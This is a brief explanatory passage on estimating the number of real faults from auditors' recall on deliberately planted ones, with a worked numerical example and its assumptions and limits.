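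Planted faults can also give a rough estimate of how many real ones exist. Suppose auditors find 12 of 20 planted faults and 6 real ones. Their recall on the planted faults is 60%, which suggests 10 real faults in total. The exact interval for 12 out of 20 is 36% to 81%, so the total could be from about 7 to 17, even before allowing for chance in how many real faults they found. The calculation assumes that real faults are as easy to find as planted ones. If they are harder, the total is probably higher than estimated. Planted faults also can't measure recall for kinds of fault that nobody thought to plant.
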